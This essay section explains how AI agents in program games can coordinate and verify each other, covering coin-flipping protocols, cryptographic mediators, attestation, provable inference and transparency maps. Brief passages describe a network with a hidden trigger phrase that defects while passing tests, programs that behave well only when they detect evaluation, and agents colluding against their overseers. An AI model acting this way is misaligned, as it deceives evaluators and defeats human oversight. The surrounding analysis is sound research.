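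2. The others can see this only from a greater depth. To deter it, the second pirate must reach depth *t* + 1 with probability at least 3/4.
3. The second pirate could then defect at depth *t* + 1 or more. To deter that, the first pirate must reach depth *t* + 2 with probability at least 3/4.
4. This contradicts the choice of *t*.

Private randomness is enough in games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate amounts, one for each player's action, because punishments then add up whether or not they happen together. In the game where the first player can take 3 points from either of the others, a defector gains 5 and can lose 3 to each of two punishers. Each punisher detects the defection with probability at least 1 − ε, so defecting lowers the defector's expected payoff if ε is below 1/6. The pirates could also cooperate by comparing program texts, as in Tennenholtz's construction,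 since every program would detect a changed text with certainty. Shared randomness lets them cooperate while keeping the flexibility of simulation.

### Choosing among the lotteries

A correlation device adds equilibria to a game but does not determine which one the players use. In the Demand Game, a coin that favours Aliceland with probability 0.6 is as stable as a fair one, and so is a coin that favours Bobbesia. Each country prefers the coin that favours it. If each follows the coin it prefers, both may demand the desert and go to war.

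Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their equilibria require a high degree of coordination because there are so many of them, but they expect conversation to help. DiGiovanni and colleagues are less optimistic about bargaining. Even when their model of program games includes correlated randomisation, players who are confident that the other side will give way still submit incompatible demands. Sauerberg and Oesterheld call the choice among equilibria an unsolved and arguably unsolvable problem.

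The objection is right that a lottery does not end the bargaining, but the lottery does change what the players bargain over. If two countries can't divide a desert, they can still divide the probability of getting it, and an even chance is an obvious compromise when their positions are alike. When their positions differ, they can argue over the odds just as they would over land.

### Tossing a coin by telephone

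In the jointly controlled lottery, the players must choose their numbers without seeing each other's. Agents that exchange messages over a network can't rely on this, because one message usually arrives first. *Coin Flipping by Telephone* (Blum, 1981) solves this problem for a divorced couple in different cities who must decide who gets the car.

The solution is for one person to commit to a choice before the other guesses it:

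1. She chooses a secret number and sends him a scrambled version of it.
2. He guesses whether the number has a certain property.
3. She reveals the number, and he checks that it produces the scrambled version. He wins if he guessed correctly.

Blum's scrambling uses a large number *n*, the product of two primes that each leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. One party chooses a number *x*, squares it, divides the result by *n* and sends the remainder to the other party. Several values of *x* give the same remainder, and half of them belong to each of two types. The other party guesses which type the chosen *x* belongs to.

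A small example shows why neither can cheat. Let *n* be 21, the product of 3 and 7. If she sends 16, her secret number could be 4, 10, 11 or 17, since the square of each leaves a remainder of 16. 4 and 17 are of one type, and 10 and 11 are of the other. He cannot tell which type she chose, however powerful his computer is. She can easily check the type of any number, but to change her answer she would need to know a number of the other type. If she knew both 4 and 10, she could find that their difference, 6, shares the factor 3 with 21. Finding a number of the other type would therefore let her factor *n*, which is infeasible if *n* is large enough. Blum used 160-digit numbers, but a modern version would need much longer ones.

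She chooses and he guesses, and neither has to trust the other to do it at random. Both have to trust that factoring is hard and that nobody can forge their signatures. He must also keep the factors of *n* secret, because she could cheat if she learned them.

But she learns the result first, when she receives his guess. If she has lost, she can stop answering and claim that his guess never came. Blum handles this with a judge who demands the signed messages and forces the parties to finish. He says the judge should be viewed as a computer, and a smart contract could now do much of the judge's work. Both agents would post their messages on a ledger. If one failed to reveal its number by a deadline, the contract would award the toss to the other, so a loser would gain nothing by going silent. The agents would have to trust the ledger to deliver messages on time, since an agent that could block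 its rival's messages could make the rival forfeit.

### What a quitter can gain

Without a judge or a ledger, the remaining party has to decide what to do when the other disappears. If he tosses his own coin whenever she doesn't reveal her number, she can complete the protocol when she has won and quit for a second chance when she has lost. This raises her probability of winning from 50 to 75 per cent.

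Adding rounds reduces this advantage but cannot remove it. *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips* (Cleve, 1986) covers any protocol in which two parties exchange messages for *r* rounds and each must end with a result even if the other quits. If honest parties always agree on the result, one party can move the other's probabilities away from 50 per cent by at least 1/(8*r* + 2). With 10 rounds, this is 1/82, or about 1.2 percentage points.

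The proof uses the result each party would fall back on if the other quit at a given moment. The two fallback results are independent before any messages are sent and always agree by the end, so some message must make agreement more likely. A party can compute its own fallback result and use it to decide whether to quit just before or just after sending that message. Cleve lists 4*r* + 1 strategies of this kind and shows that their average bias is at least the stated amount, so at least one achieves it.

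Cleve also describes a protocol in which the parties toss many coins and take the majority. If one party stops revealing its numbers, the other fills in the rest at random. Quitting affects only the coin in progress, which can change the result only if the count is nearly tied. With 101 tosses, a single coin decides the majority about 8 per cent of the time. The possible bias is proportional to 1/√*r*, where *r* is the number of rounds, so a hundred times as many rounds make it only ten times smaller.

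After more than twenty years, Moran, Naor and Segev closed the gap between this protocol and Cleve's limit. *An Optimally Fair Coin Toss* gives a two-party protocol whose bias falls in proportion to 1/*r*, as fast as the limit allows. For larger groups, Buchbinder, Haitner and colleagues (2021) studied protocols that withstand any number of dishonest parties. The bias of the best earlier protocol for such groups grew in proportion to the number of parties.

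If more than half the parties are honest, they can make the bias negligible, given standard cryptographic assumptions. Cleve proved that this is impossible once half are dishonest. Two agents that distrust each other might therefore invite several independent agents to join the draw. They would then have to trust that most of the group is honest, which is doubtful if one company runs several of the agents.

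Cleve's limit matters less when a party that quits clearly loses. The theorem allows a dishonest party to bias the result in either direction, including against itself. An agent that wants to win gains nothing from a bias towards losing, so the rule that silence forfeits the toss removes the incentive to quit, provided that somebody can establish who went silent and enforce the result.

### Replacing the mediator

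A coin toss gives both players the same result, but the three cards in Chicken work only if each player sees just its own instruction. Imre Bárány showed that two players with unlimited computing power cannot produce such private signals by talking to each other, so they can reach only averages of the game's Nash equilibria. Bárány's method requires at least four players, and the extra players help to hide information.

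Cryptography removes this obstacle for players whose computing power is limited. Dodis, Halevi and Rabin, in *A Cryptographic Solution to a Game Theoretic Problem*, prove that two such players can replace the mediator in any correlated equilibrium by exchanging messages before the game. With the three Chicken cards, their protocol works roughly like this:

1. One player, the preparer, encrypts the two instructions on each card separately, shuffles the cards and sends them to the other player, the chooser.
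2. The chooser picks a card at random and sends back the preparer's instruction from it, after encrypting it afresh so that the preparer cannot tell which card it came from.
3. The preparer decrypts this instruction and learns what to do.
4. The preparer reveals the chooser's instructions on all three cards, in their shuffled order. The chooser looks up the one on the card it picked.

If the chooser's instruction is to swerve, two of the three cards match it, and the chooser cannot tell which of them tells the preparer to dare. To prevent cheating, the players add zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a player followed the rules without revealing anything else. The whole exchange takes five messages.

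The players have to trust the encryption but no third party. They must also expect punishment for quitting, since the preparer learns its instruction first and could quit before the other player learns its own. Dodis and colleagues let the remaining player hold the quitter to its minimax payoff. In Chicken, the remaining player dares, and the quitter can get at most 2. A preparer that finishes the protocol expects 4 if told to swerve and 7 if told to dare. Dodis and colleagues prove that in every correlated equilibrium, a player expects at least its minimax payoff from following any instruction it receives, so it never gains by quitting if punishment follows.

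The weak point is that a player who quits may not be punished. In some games, punishing the quitter also hurts the punisher, who might prefer not to do it. Game theorists call such a threat empty. Dodis and colleagues say that their result extends to many correlated equilibria without empty threats, and *Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols* proposes a variant of their protocol that avoids empty threats for some equilibria. But Hubáček, Nielsen and Rosen show in *Limits on the Power of Cryptographic Cheap Talk* that in some two-player games no cryptographic protocol can replace the mediator without relying on empty threats.

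An agent's threat to punish quitters is credible if it has bound itself to carry it out. However, two agents that can bind themselves this way can probably also bind themselves to follow the result of a public lottery, which is simpler and can reach better payoffs. Private signals are therefore most useful to agents that can communicate securely but can't make binding commitments.

*Smart Contracts for Trustless Sampling of Correlated Equilibria* moves the mediator onto a blockchain. Ordinary random numbers on a blockchain are public, so they cannot provide private signals. One of its two protocols uses oblivious transfer, in which a receiver gets one item from a sender's list without learning the others, and the sender does not learn which item the receiver took. The other protocol uses short zero-knowledge proofs, which lower the fees when players have many actions.

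### Public randomness beacons

Agents that need only a public lottery can use a randomness beacon, a service that publishes fresh random numbers at set times. Beforehand, the agents agree on a future publication time and on which numbers lead to which outcome. If they waited until the number appeared, each agent would propose a rule that made itself the winner. The agents must also commit to their programs before publication, or an agent could choose its program to suit the number.

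If a single operator runs the beacon, the agents must trust that nobody influences the number or learns it early. An operator colluding with Aliceland could tell Aliceland the next number before the countries agree on the rule. The agents can reduce this risk by adding the beacon's number to numbers they each committed to beforehand, as in the jointly controlled lottery. The result is fair if at least one of the numbers is random and independent of the others. However, this brings back the problem of quitting, because an agent that sees it will lose can refuse to reveal its number.

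Blockchain beacons instead combine numbers from several contributors. If the contributors commit to their numbers and then reveal them one by one, the last to reveal sees the result before anyone else and can withhold its number. If the others then compute the result without it, the last contributor gets a second draw, like the quitter in the telephone toss. A deposit meant to deter this must be larger than any bribe a player might offer the contributor. A design that lets a majority of contributors recover a missing number prevents the second draw, but the agents must then trust that no majority colludes.

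A player that merely uses a beacon can't stop the draw by walking away, and anyone can check the published number afterwards. The loser can still refuse to act on the result, so the agents also need a binding commitment unless the loser would accept the outcome out of self-interest.

Beacons can also supply the shared sequence for Cooper and colleagues' programs, since a fixed formula can expand one published number into as many as the programs need. Each program must then take the sequence as an input instead of fetching it from the network. If a program fetched the number itself, it would always run at the same time step, even when another program tried to simulate it at an earlier one, so the chain of simulations might never end.

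## Revealing source code and proving that it is the code that runs

Shared random numbers are easy to check, because anyone can look up what a beacon published. The programs that use them are much harder to check. A program game simply gives each program the true code of the others. Outside the model, this takes four steps:

1. The owner chooses to reveal the program.
2. The program that acts is the one the owner revealed.
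3. Nobody changes or overrides it before it acts.
4. The reader can work out what it will do.

### What the owner gives away

Anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them, run them and train them further, and the owner can't take them back. For a company whose main asset is its model, this alone may rule out publication.

Revealing source code can also expose its owner's secrets. If a house buyer's negotiating program records that the house is worth $20,000 to him, a seller who reads it will ask for nearly that much. An AI agent's instructions and memory may hold information about customers who never agreed to its release.

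A readable program is also easier to exploit. DiGiovanni and colleagues give the example of two AI assistants that each pick a time slot for a meeting. Meeting in slot 1 is worth 3 to the first player and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth the reverse, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If they pick different slots, they don't meet and both get 0. Suppose the second player's program picks slot 1 if the other program's code is "always slot 1", and slot 2 otherwise. This sensibly avoids a missed meeting, but if the first player expects it, they will submit "always slot 1" and get 3. If each player expects the other to be this accommodating, the first submits "always slot 1", the second submits "always slot 2", and both get 0.

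Publishing an agent's weights also lets an opponent try millions of messages on its own copy until it finds one that makes the agent concede.

The other side may also read a program without revealing its own. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a conditional program such as DupocBot limits the harm, because it can't prove anything about code it has not seen and so defects. A player who hides its program therefore gets at most 0, but it still keeps whatever it learned about the other owner's technology and secrets. The two sides could exchange cryptographic fingerprints of their programs before revealing them, so that neither could switch programs after reading the other's. But whoever reveals second can still read the other's program and then refuse to reveal its own, just as the loser in Blum's coin toss can refuse to continue.

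### Hashes and reproducible builds

The usual fingerprint for a program is a cryptographic hash. Changing one character of the file changes the hash completely, so anyone who has the program can check it against a hash its owner published earlier.

For a large file, the owner can hash the pieces separately, then hash the hashes in pairs until only one is left. This structure is called a Merkle tree. If the file has about a million pieces, the owner can prove that a single piece belongs to it by supplying 20 hashes.

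A hash identifies a text, but computers usually run machine code that a compiler produces from the text. Compiling the same text twice often gives different files because the compiler may include the time or the names of folders. A reproducible build removes these differences, so anyone who compiles the published text with the stated tools gets the same machine code and can compute the hash that the running program should have.

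An agent that reads another agent's source code still has to trust the compiler that turns it into a running program. In a 1984 lecture, the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a compiler that added a back door to programs and copied this trick into new versions of itself, leaving no trace in any source code. Building the program with several unrelated compilers makes this kind of fraud much harder.

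Neural networks have no good equivalent of a reproducible build. The training run that produces their weights is usually too expensive to repeat, and repeating it might not give identical weights. A reader can confirm that two files of weights are the same, but not that the training the owner describes produced them.

### Remote attestation

Readers also need evidence of what is running on a machine they cannot inspect. A trusted execution environment is a part of a computer that the processor isolates from all other software, including the operating system. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains how such hardware can report on itself, a process called remote attestation:

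1. When the program starts, the processor hashes its code and configuration.
2. The reader sends a new random number, so that the owner cannot reuse an old report.
3. The processor signs a report containing the hash and the random number, using a key that the manufacturer vouches for.
4. The reader checks the signature and the random number, and compares the hash with that of the approved program.

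The hash can cover a whole virtual machine, which, according to *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), includes the software that runs the agent, the model weights and the context in which they run. Attestation also needs far less computation than a cryptographic proof.

The reader has to trust the manufacturer and the hardware, and researchers have repeatedly broken such hardware. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) showed that somebody with physical access to a server could use a small, cheap device to forge reports from an Intel system. *Mior* (XCA, September 2026) describes a way to forge reports from an AMD system using software alone. Requiring reports from both makers' processors would therefore have given less protection than it seems.

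A genuine report can also mislead. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) covers research in which a client checked a legitimate server but sent its data to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented this.

These failures matter more in a program game than in ordinary cloud computing. A cloud customer mainly fears a dishonest employee or an intruder at the cloud company. In a program game, the agent's owner has a motive to cheat and may also own the server, which would give them unlimited physical access to it. Attestation is much stronger evidence if the server is in a building that the agent's owner cannot enter.

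### Proofs that a model produced an output

A cryptographic proof does not depend on who owns the hardware. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes how a provider can commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. Roughly, the provider turns the model's calculation into a huge set of equations, commits to all the intermediate numbers, and answers challenges at random points it could not predict. If any number is wrong, the check almost certainly fails. The verifier needs the commitment, the prompt, the output and the proof, but not the weights.

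These equations need exact numbers, but ordinary inference rounds results in ways that can vary between runs. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) therefore replaces the model with an integer version in which every rounding has one correct answer. On a standard text, the integer version's most likely next token differs from the original model's at 13.7 per cent of positions. The integer version of one 32-billion-parameter model scored 81.8 per cent on a general knowledge test, and the original scored 83.2 per cent. The owner must deploy the integer version, because the proof doesn't cover the original.

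The overhead of proving has fallen quickly. In November 2025, *DiFR* still called it prohibitive, citing 803 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. A year later, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported on a system that handles 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for each token. The table compares this system and Solberg's with two methods that *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) tested on a smaller model: zkLLM, a full proof system from 2024, and a lighter method that checks only a sample of the calculation.

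| System | Parameters | Proving speed | Proof size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 7 billion | 388 seconds for one inference | 0.18 MB | 2.4 seconds |
| Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 141 MB | 19 seconds |
| FlashProve | 400 billion | about 110 tokens per second | 19 MB | 17 seconds |
| Sampled check | 7 billion | 6 milliseconds to commit | 3.4 MB | 12 milliseconds |

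A full proof still takes 41 to 50 times as much computation as the inference itself with Sable, and about 72 to 94 times as much with FlashProve. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) gives a range of 10 to 1,000 times for earlier systems. But a negotiating agent might only have to prove its final decision. Solberg estimates that a proof for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents, which is negligible in any dispute that justifies an elaborate agreement.

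The systems also differ in what they prove. Sable covers the whole reply, including random sampling from a seed that the provider did not choose, so it can show that an agent played a mixed strategy honestly. According to Solberg, FlashProve does not check sampling, and by default each proof covers only one token. However, FlashProve hides the weights, while about 19,000 Sable proofs would together reveal them, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public.

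Software errors are another risk. The FlashProve team proved the protocol's main properties in Lean, but Pogorelec reports that Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match.

Readers who already have the weights can more simply run the model again. Rerunning the same model can give slightly different results, so they need a check that tolerates small differences. *TOPLOC* (Ong et al.) stores a 258-byte fingerprint of the model's internal activity for every 32 new tokens, and reports no false alarms or missed substitutions in its tests. *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) presents a protocol that lets readers without powerful hardware rent it without having to trust the company that runs the model.

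Sampled checks work well when agents deal with each other repeatedly, because the penalty for being caught can outweigh the chance of escaping detection. A full proof, which costs a few cents, is better for a single decisive move.

### From launch to action

An attestation report describes a program as it was when it started. If the program later downloads new instructions, its hash stays the same. The simulated system in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) has a similar gap, because it checks an agent when a request first enters the network but not the agents that the request reaches later.

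One remedy is for the program to create a signing key inside the protected environment and never release it. The other side then accepts only actions signed with that key, so the owner cannot pass off another program's action as the approved program's, as long as the hardware's protection isn't broken. The owner can still switch off the machine, so the agreement has to specify what happens if no signed action arrives. In the Demand Game, the other commission could treat a missing action as a refusal to disarm.

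A public blockchain makes it even harder to substitute a different program. Anyone can read the code, and many computers run it and compare results, so no single owner decides which program runs. However, everything the program uses also becomes public, and running a large language model this way would take far too much computation because so many computers repeat the work.

Developers therefore run the model elsewhere and use the blockchain to record evidence. In the system that *VeriLLM* (2025) describes, the operator puts hashes of the model's intermediate results on the ledger. A verifiable random function then picks which results to check, and anyone can rerun those parts of the computation. If a result doesn't match, the checker can open a dispute, which a zero-knowledge proof settles if necessary. One honest checker is enough to expose cheating, but cheating goes undetected if nobody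 checks, and a harmful action may be impossible to reverse by the time someone does.

### What counts as an agent's code

An AI agent's behaviour depends on its weights, prompt, sampling settings, tools and memory, and on the conventional software that connects them. Two agents with identical weights can act in opposite ways if one is prompted to honour an agreement and the other to break it at the first opportunity.

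*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* checks the model, the code of each approved tool, and a hash of the system prompt, but not the rest of the software or the machine. Proofs of inference also cover only part of the agent. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) point out that existing systems for language models prove only a single run of the model, so a dishonest provider could still invent a web search result and use it to steer the agent.

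Tools and memory can also undermine a commitment. If an agent can read its owner's messages while it plays, the owner can send new orders after the other side has approved the code. Even when nobody is trying to evade the commitment, an agent's memory changes with each conversation, which makes the published hash out of date.

To make an agent behave like a program in a program game, its owner would have to freeze its memory, include every tool in the published package and cut off all other inputs. This would make the agent less useful because it could no longer look up facts or consult its owner. A sensible compromise is to freeze only the part that makes the binding decision and let an ordinary agent gather information beforehand.

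### What weights tell a reader

Formal proofs about large networks are infeasible, so a reader who has the weights has to rely mostly on tests. A network that defects against its partners only after a particular phrase appears in its input will pass every test that leaves the phrase out.

Comparing the weights with those of a trusted model doesn't solve the problem, because a small amount of extra training could add such a trigger. Even for short programs, similarity in text is different from similarity in behaviour, and Duclaux and colleagues measure the two separately.

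Another approach is to check an agent's conduct instead of its code. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) describes a system that certifies whether an agent's observed actions have stayed within the limits set by its authorised job. This is useful for ongoing work, where a breach can lead to the agent's removal, but it offers little protection in a one-off bargain, where the first breach may be the only one that matters.

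### How a program would have answered others

A safe Pareto improvement may require whoever reads the other program to know more than what it will do. Suppose Bobbesia's commission will demand the desert, and Bobbesia is deciding whether to accept the disarmed version of the Demand Game. Bobbesia correctly predicts that if it accepts, Aliceland's commission will make a demand too. The table shows Bobbesia's real payoffs for two programs that Aliceland might have submitted.

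| Aliceland's program | Bobbesia refuses | Bobbesia accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Demands either way | −3 | 1 |
| Demands only if Bobbesia accepts | 2 | 1 |

If Aliceland would have demanded the desert anyway, accepting saves Bobbesia from a war and gains it 4 points. If Aliceland demands the desert only because a clash has become harmless, accepting leaves Bobbesia 1 point worse off. Aliceland acts the same way in both cases after Bobbesia accepts, so Bobbesia can tell the programs apart only by finding out what Aliceland's program would have done if Bobbesia had refused.

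DiGiovanni calls this the problem of verifiable logical counterfactuals. It also arises for renegotiation programs, which DiGiovanni and colleagues designed. A renegotiation program plays a default strategy unless the result would be inefficient. In that case, it switches to a better outcome if the other program agrees to the same one. To tell whether the default result would be inefficient, each program has to calculate what the two default strategies would do against each other. If the renegotiation succeeds, those strategies are never played against each other, so nobody can check the calculation by observing the game.

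A reader with the full code can run it against as many imaginary opponents as necessary. A proof of inference covers only one response to one prompt, but the reader can ask for more proofs. A 95 per cent chance of catching a program that defects one time in twenty requires 59 runs, which would cost less than $4 at Solberg's price. As in any simulation, the prompts must look exactly like the real game.

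DiGiovanni raises the possibility of a simpler method, in which a player gives its representative a surrogate goal, a new goal added so that threats will target it instead of what the player really cares about. If the player leaves all the bargaining to that representative, the other side might only have to verify the change of goal, without checking how the representative would have responded to every other program. DiGiovanni leaves open whether this works. For a neural network it may not be any easier, since nobody can yet reliably read a goal from the weights.

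Even perfectly readable code does not help if the other agent chooses to ignore the details. DiGiovanni notes that an agent may worry that responding to fine-grained information would let others exploit it. The agent might then respond only to a crude fact, such as whether its counterpart uses safe Pareto improvements at all, and bargain harder against every agent that does.

### Auditors and neutral ground

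An owner who won't publish a program can show it to an auditor. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that the audit has to be linked to attestation, because attestation alone lets an owner show that some secret program is running, but not that it is trustworthy. A proof that certain code is safe also doesn't show that the agent is running it. To link the two, the auditor inspects the program and signs a statement about its hash, which reveals nothing about the code. Attestation then shows that a program with this hash is running.

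Showing the code only to an auditor protects the owner's technology from everyone else. The other side must trust the auditor's honesty and competence, and an auditor can't interpret a neural network any better than other readers can. The audit would also have to cover how the program responds to programs other than the one it will face. Two hostile countries may struggle to agree on an auditor, though each could appoint its own and require both to sign.

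Alternatively, both sides can send their programs to a neutral computer. The computer gives each program the other's code, runs them and releases only the resulting actions, so neither owner sees the other's program. Neither program can read the other's code without revealing its own. *Who Governs the Machine?* describes a related design, the Trusted Agent Platform, which puts several agents in one protected virtual machine and combines their hashes into a single attested identity.

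The players still have to decide which computer to trust. Anthropic writes that a separate keyserver determines whether an environment on its protected servers is trustworthy, and says it is exploring ways for other parties to check the code and run independent keyservers. In a program game, each player could run its own keyserver, which would release the key to that player's encrypted program only after the neutral computer had passed its checks.

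The computer must also restrict what the programs can send out, or one program could send its owner the other program's code. If the only output is a choice between two actions, a program can leak at most one bit per game. A player might still extract a secret over thousands of games against the same program, so the host should limit how many they can play.

Running two programs on a neutral machine does not stop one from reading the other's code and exploiting it. If the house buyer's program contains the figure of $20,000, the seller's program can read it and ask for nearly that much, even though the seller never sees the code.

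## Partial and selective disclosure

An agent can know something useful about another without reading its code. For example, it may have the other's test results or know that both run on the same base model. Whether this is enough for cooperation depends mainly on whether an agent could cheat without changing what the other sees.

### Transparency maps

Duclaux and colleagues describe partial knowledge with a transparency map, a rule stating what each program learns about the program it faces. In their model, a program doesn't receive the other program as input. It receives a belief, which is a probability for each program the other player might have submitted. If Σ is the set of allowed programs and Δ(Σ) is the set of beliefs about them, player *i*'s transparency map is a function

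τᵢ : Σ → Δ(Σ),

where τᵢ(π) is the belief that player *i*'s program receives when the other player submits π. If this belief always gives π probability 1, the result is an ordinary program game. If the belief is the same for every π, the programs learn nothing and the players are in effect choosing actions in the base game. Most real cases lie in between. For example, a program might learn only that its opponent is one of three products from a certain company.

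A player has undetectable deviations if it can always change what its program does without changing what the other program learns. More exactly, for any program the player might submit, any belief that program might receive, and any action, there must be another allowed program that takes that action on receiving that belief and looks the same to the other program.

Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the program game adds nothing to the base game. The outcomes of its pure equilibria (those in which nobody picks a program at random) are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the base game. The proof is short:

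1. Take two programs in equilibrium, and suppose they play actions *a* and *b*.
2. Let *x* be player 1's best reply to *b*. Player 1 could submit a program that plays *x* and looks the same as its current one.
3. Player 2's program would receive the same belief as before, so it would still play *b*.
4. Player 1 cannot gain by switching programs in equilibrium, so *a* must already be as good a reply to *b* as *x* is.
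5. The same argument applies to player 2, so *a* and *b* form a Nash equilibrium of the base game.

In the other direction, two programs that always play the actions of a base-game equilibrium are in equilibrium under any transparency map.

Suppose two players in the Prisoner's Dilemma test each other's programs on 1,000 known scenarios and see only the results. Either player can submit a program that cooperates in all 1,000 and defects in the real game. A perfect score is therefore no evidence of how a program will play the real game, so both players defect. Adding scenarios does not help if the program can still distinguish the real game from a test. Duclaux and colleagues note that evaluators of AI systems face the same problem when a system recognises that it is being evaluated.

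### Eight programs that read each other exactly

The theorem shows when information is useless, but not how much is enough. Duclaux and colleagues explored that question with a library of eight programs for the Prisoner's Dilemma, starting with full transparency.

| Program | Rule |
|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Always cooperates |
| DefectBot | Always defects |
| TitForTatBot | Does what the other program does against CooperateBot |
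| DBot | Does the opposite of what the other program does against DefectBot |
| OBot | Cooperates only with programs that cooperate with both CooperateBot and DefectBot |
| EBot | Defects against programs that cooperate with DefectBot; cooperates with the rest if they cooperate with CooperateBot or with a program that mirrors them |
| DupocBot | Cooperates only if it proves that the other program cooperates with it |
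| CupodBot | Defects only if it proves that the other program defects against it |

They worked out the result of every pairing and then computed all the equilibria, including those in which players pick programs at random. The equilibria fall into three groups.

| Group | Programs that players use | Chance of mutual cooperation | Payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cooperation | DupocBot, alone or mixed with CooperateBot, TitForTatBot or both | 1 | 2 |
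| Partial cooperation | CooperateBot (1/2), OBot (1/3) and EBot (1/6) | 11/18 | 1.5 |
| Full defection | DefectBot, alone or mixed with OBot | 0 | 0 |

DupocBot is the only program that every fully cooperative equilibrium requires, and both players use it with probability at least 1/9. One such equilibrium mixes CooperateBot (2/3) with DupocBot (1/3). Against this mixture, DefectBot gets 3 from CooperateBot and 0 from DupocBot, for an average of 2, the same as the cooperators get. If DupocBot were any rarer in this mixture, DefectBot would get more than the cooperators.

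Duclaux and colleagues used replicator dynamics to see which equilibrium a population would reach. In this model, a program becomes more common whenever it earns more than the population's average. They started 1,000 populations with random shares of the eight programs, and all 1,000 ended in full cooperation, even though full defection is also an equilibrium. CooperateBot, DupocBot and TitForTatBot all survived in 955 populations, and DupocBot survived in every one, with a final share of at least 15 per cent.

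The result held up fairly well when two programs were added to the library. One cooperates with everyone except DupocBot and the other with everyone except CupodBot, and 97.5 per cent of populations still reached full cooperation. Two of the original pairings depend on the open question about proof lengths, and under the less convenient answer the figure was 95.9 per cent. However, these are a few hand-picked programs, and random starting shares do not predict what developers will build.

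### Blurring the view

Duclaux and colleagues then gave each program only a belief about its opponent that assigned more probability to programs resembling the actual opponent. They used a behavioural measure of resemblance, which counts the opponents against which two programs act differently, and a syntactic measure, which compares the structure of the programs' code.

The transparency level *t* is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the map removes. Narrowing eight equally likely programs to four gives a level of 1/3, and narrowing them to two gives 2/3. Each program also has a level of caution, α. It cooperates if it assigns a total probability of at least α to opponents with which it would cooperate. If α is 0.8, this version of DupocBot cooperates only when it assigns a probability of at least 80 per cent to opponents whose cooperation it can prove. Unlike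 the original DupocBot, it can lose to a defector that resembles a cooperator.

The table shows the lowest transparency level at which full cooperation is an equilibrium.

| Caution (α) | Behavioural measure | Syntactic measure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every simulated population reached full cooperation at or above these thresholds. Below them, populations settled on mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges where they cycled between programs and both sides cooperated about 20 per cent of the time. For example, with a caution of 0.8 and the behavioural measure, mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome at *t* = 0.47, but every population cooperates fully at *t* = 0.48. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium at every level of transparency.

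The exact thresholds deserve little weight. If the question about proof lengths is answered the other way, full cooperation still appears at high transparency, but there is no longer a single threshold. The thresholds also depend on how the programs use their beliefs. With the behavioural measure, the eight programs produce eight different beliefs at any transparency above zero, so a program given the map could identify its opponent exactly. The programs in the library only add up probabilities and compare the total with α. The experiment therefore shows how much transparency this rule needs, and cooperation may be possible with far less.

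More transparency is not always desirable, because it can also help AI agents collude against the people or systems overseeing them.

### One number for similarity

A much weaker signal can also support cooperation. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein et al., 2023) studies programs that observe only one number, which measures how different they are from each other. A mediator might supply this number, or the programs might infer it from a shared code base.

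In the paper's main example, each player submits a program with a threshold. Each program receives the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each. It cooperates if this number is no greater than its own threshold. If both thresholds are 1, both programs always cooperate.

Suppose player 1 lowers its threshold to 1 − *x*, where *x* is at most 1/2. The gap is now *x*, so player 2's program cooperates with probability 1 − *x*. Player 1's program sees the same gap and also has a stricter threshold, so it cooperates with probability 1 − 2*x*. With the standard payoffs, player 1 expects

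3(1 − *x*) − (1 − 2*x*) = 2 − *x*,

which is less than the 2 it had before. Player 1 saves 2*x* by cooperating less often but loses 3*x* because player 2 does too. Raising the threshold doesn't help either, since it widens the gap without saving anything. Two thresholds of 1 are therefore an equilibrium. This works as long as the other player's cooperation is worth at least twice what one's own costs.

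The players still have to coordinate on a threshold, because any value above 0 and up to 1 is an equilibrium if both choose it. At 0.5 they cooperate only half the time, and if both thresholds are 0 or below, they always defect. The shape of the noise also affects how often they can cooperate. If it follows a bell curve and cooperation is worth exactly twice its cost, the players can't cooperate more than half the time in equilibrium.

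Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues also prove a folk theorem. Any strategies that give each player at least the minimax payoff are an equilibrium outcome under some measure of difference, even if the measure can only be 0 or 1. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the measure in the proof is 0 if the other player submitted exactly the prescribed program and 1 otherwise, so it serves the same purpose as Tennenholtz's comparison of texts.

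Their more useful result is for more natural measures of how much two programs differ. It covers symmetric games in which each player's payoff is a sum of separate amounts from the two players' actions, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If the measure treats the players alike, is lowest for exact copies, and reveals little when programs are very different, then any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on gives both players the same payoff. This is because a player who was getting less could submit a copy of the other player's program. Full transparency lacks this safeguard and allows unequal bargains.

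Learning agents don't find these equilibria easily. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues trained pairs of neural networks on a more complex Prisoner's Dilemma, with the networks taking turns to improve against each other. All 26 pairs that started from scratch ended close to mutual defection. In another 28 pairs, each network first learned to do well against both copies of itself and random networks, and 26 of these pairs ended in partial cooperation. The average payoff was about −2.8, where mutual defection gives −5 and full cooperation gives −1.

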